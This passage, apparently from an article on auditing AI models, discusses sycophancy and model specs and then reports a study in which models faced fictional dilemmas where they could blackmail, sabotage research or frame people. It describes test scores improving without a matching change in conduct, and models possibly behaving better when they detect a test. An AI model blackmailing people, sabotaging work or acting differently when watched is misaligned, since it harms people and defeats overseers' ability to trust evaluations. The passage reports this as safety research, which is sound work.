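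Whether a feature is a fault can depend on the user. Community Alignment raters strongly preferred lists to paragraphs on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of them preferred paragraphs. A user setting could satisfy both groups. Sycophancy is easier to judge because OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it. Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, called a constitution. An auditor can compare a feature with such a document, but someone still has to interpret the vague parts.

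### Training on the audit

Developers want to train away the problems an audit finds, and the audit's own test cases are the most obvious training material. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic did this. Its tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of them.

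The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the unethical option, which lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1 percent. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The test score was a proxy for good conduct in general, and it improved without a matching improvement in conduct.

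In another dataset, users faced the dilemmas and the model gave them advice. This dataset was about one twenty-eighth the size of the larger set but reduced misbehaviour on the original test just as much. The model trained on it also did best on a broader alignment assessment. Because the advice looked so different from the original test, a better score on that test was stronger evidence that the model's behaviour had changed more generally.

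Kutasov and colleagues see the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. Even a test kept out of training can give a falsely good result if a model responds to signs of a test by behaving better than it would in ordinary use.
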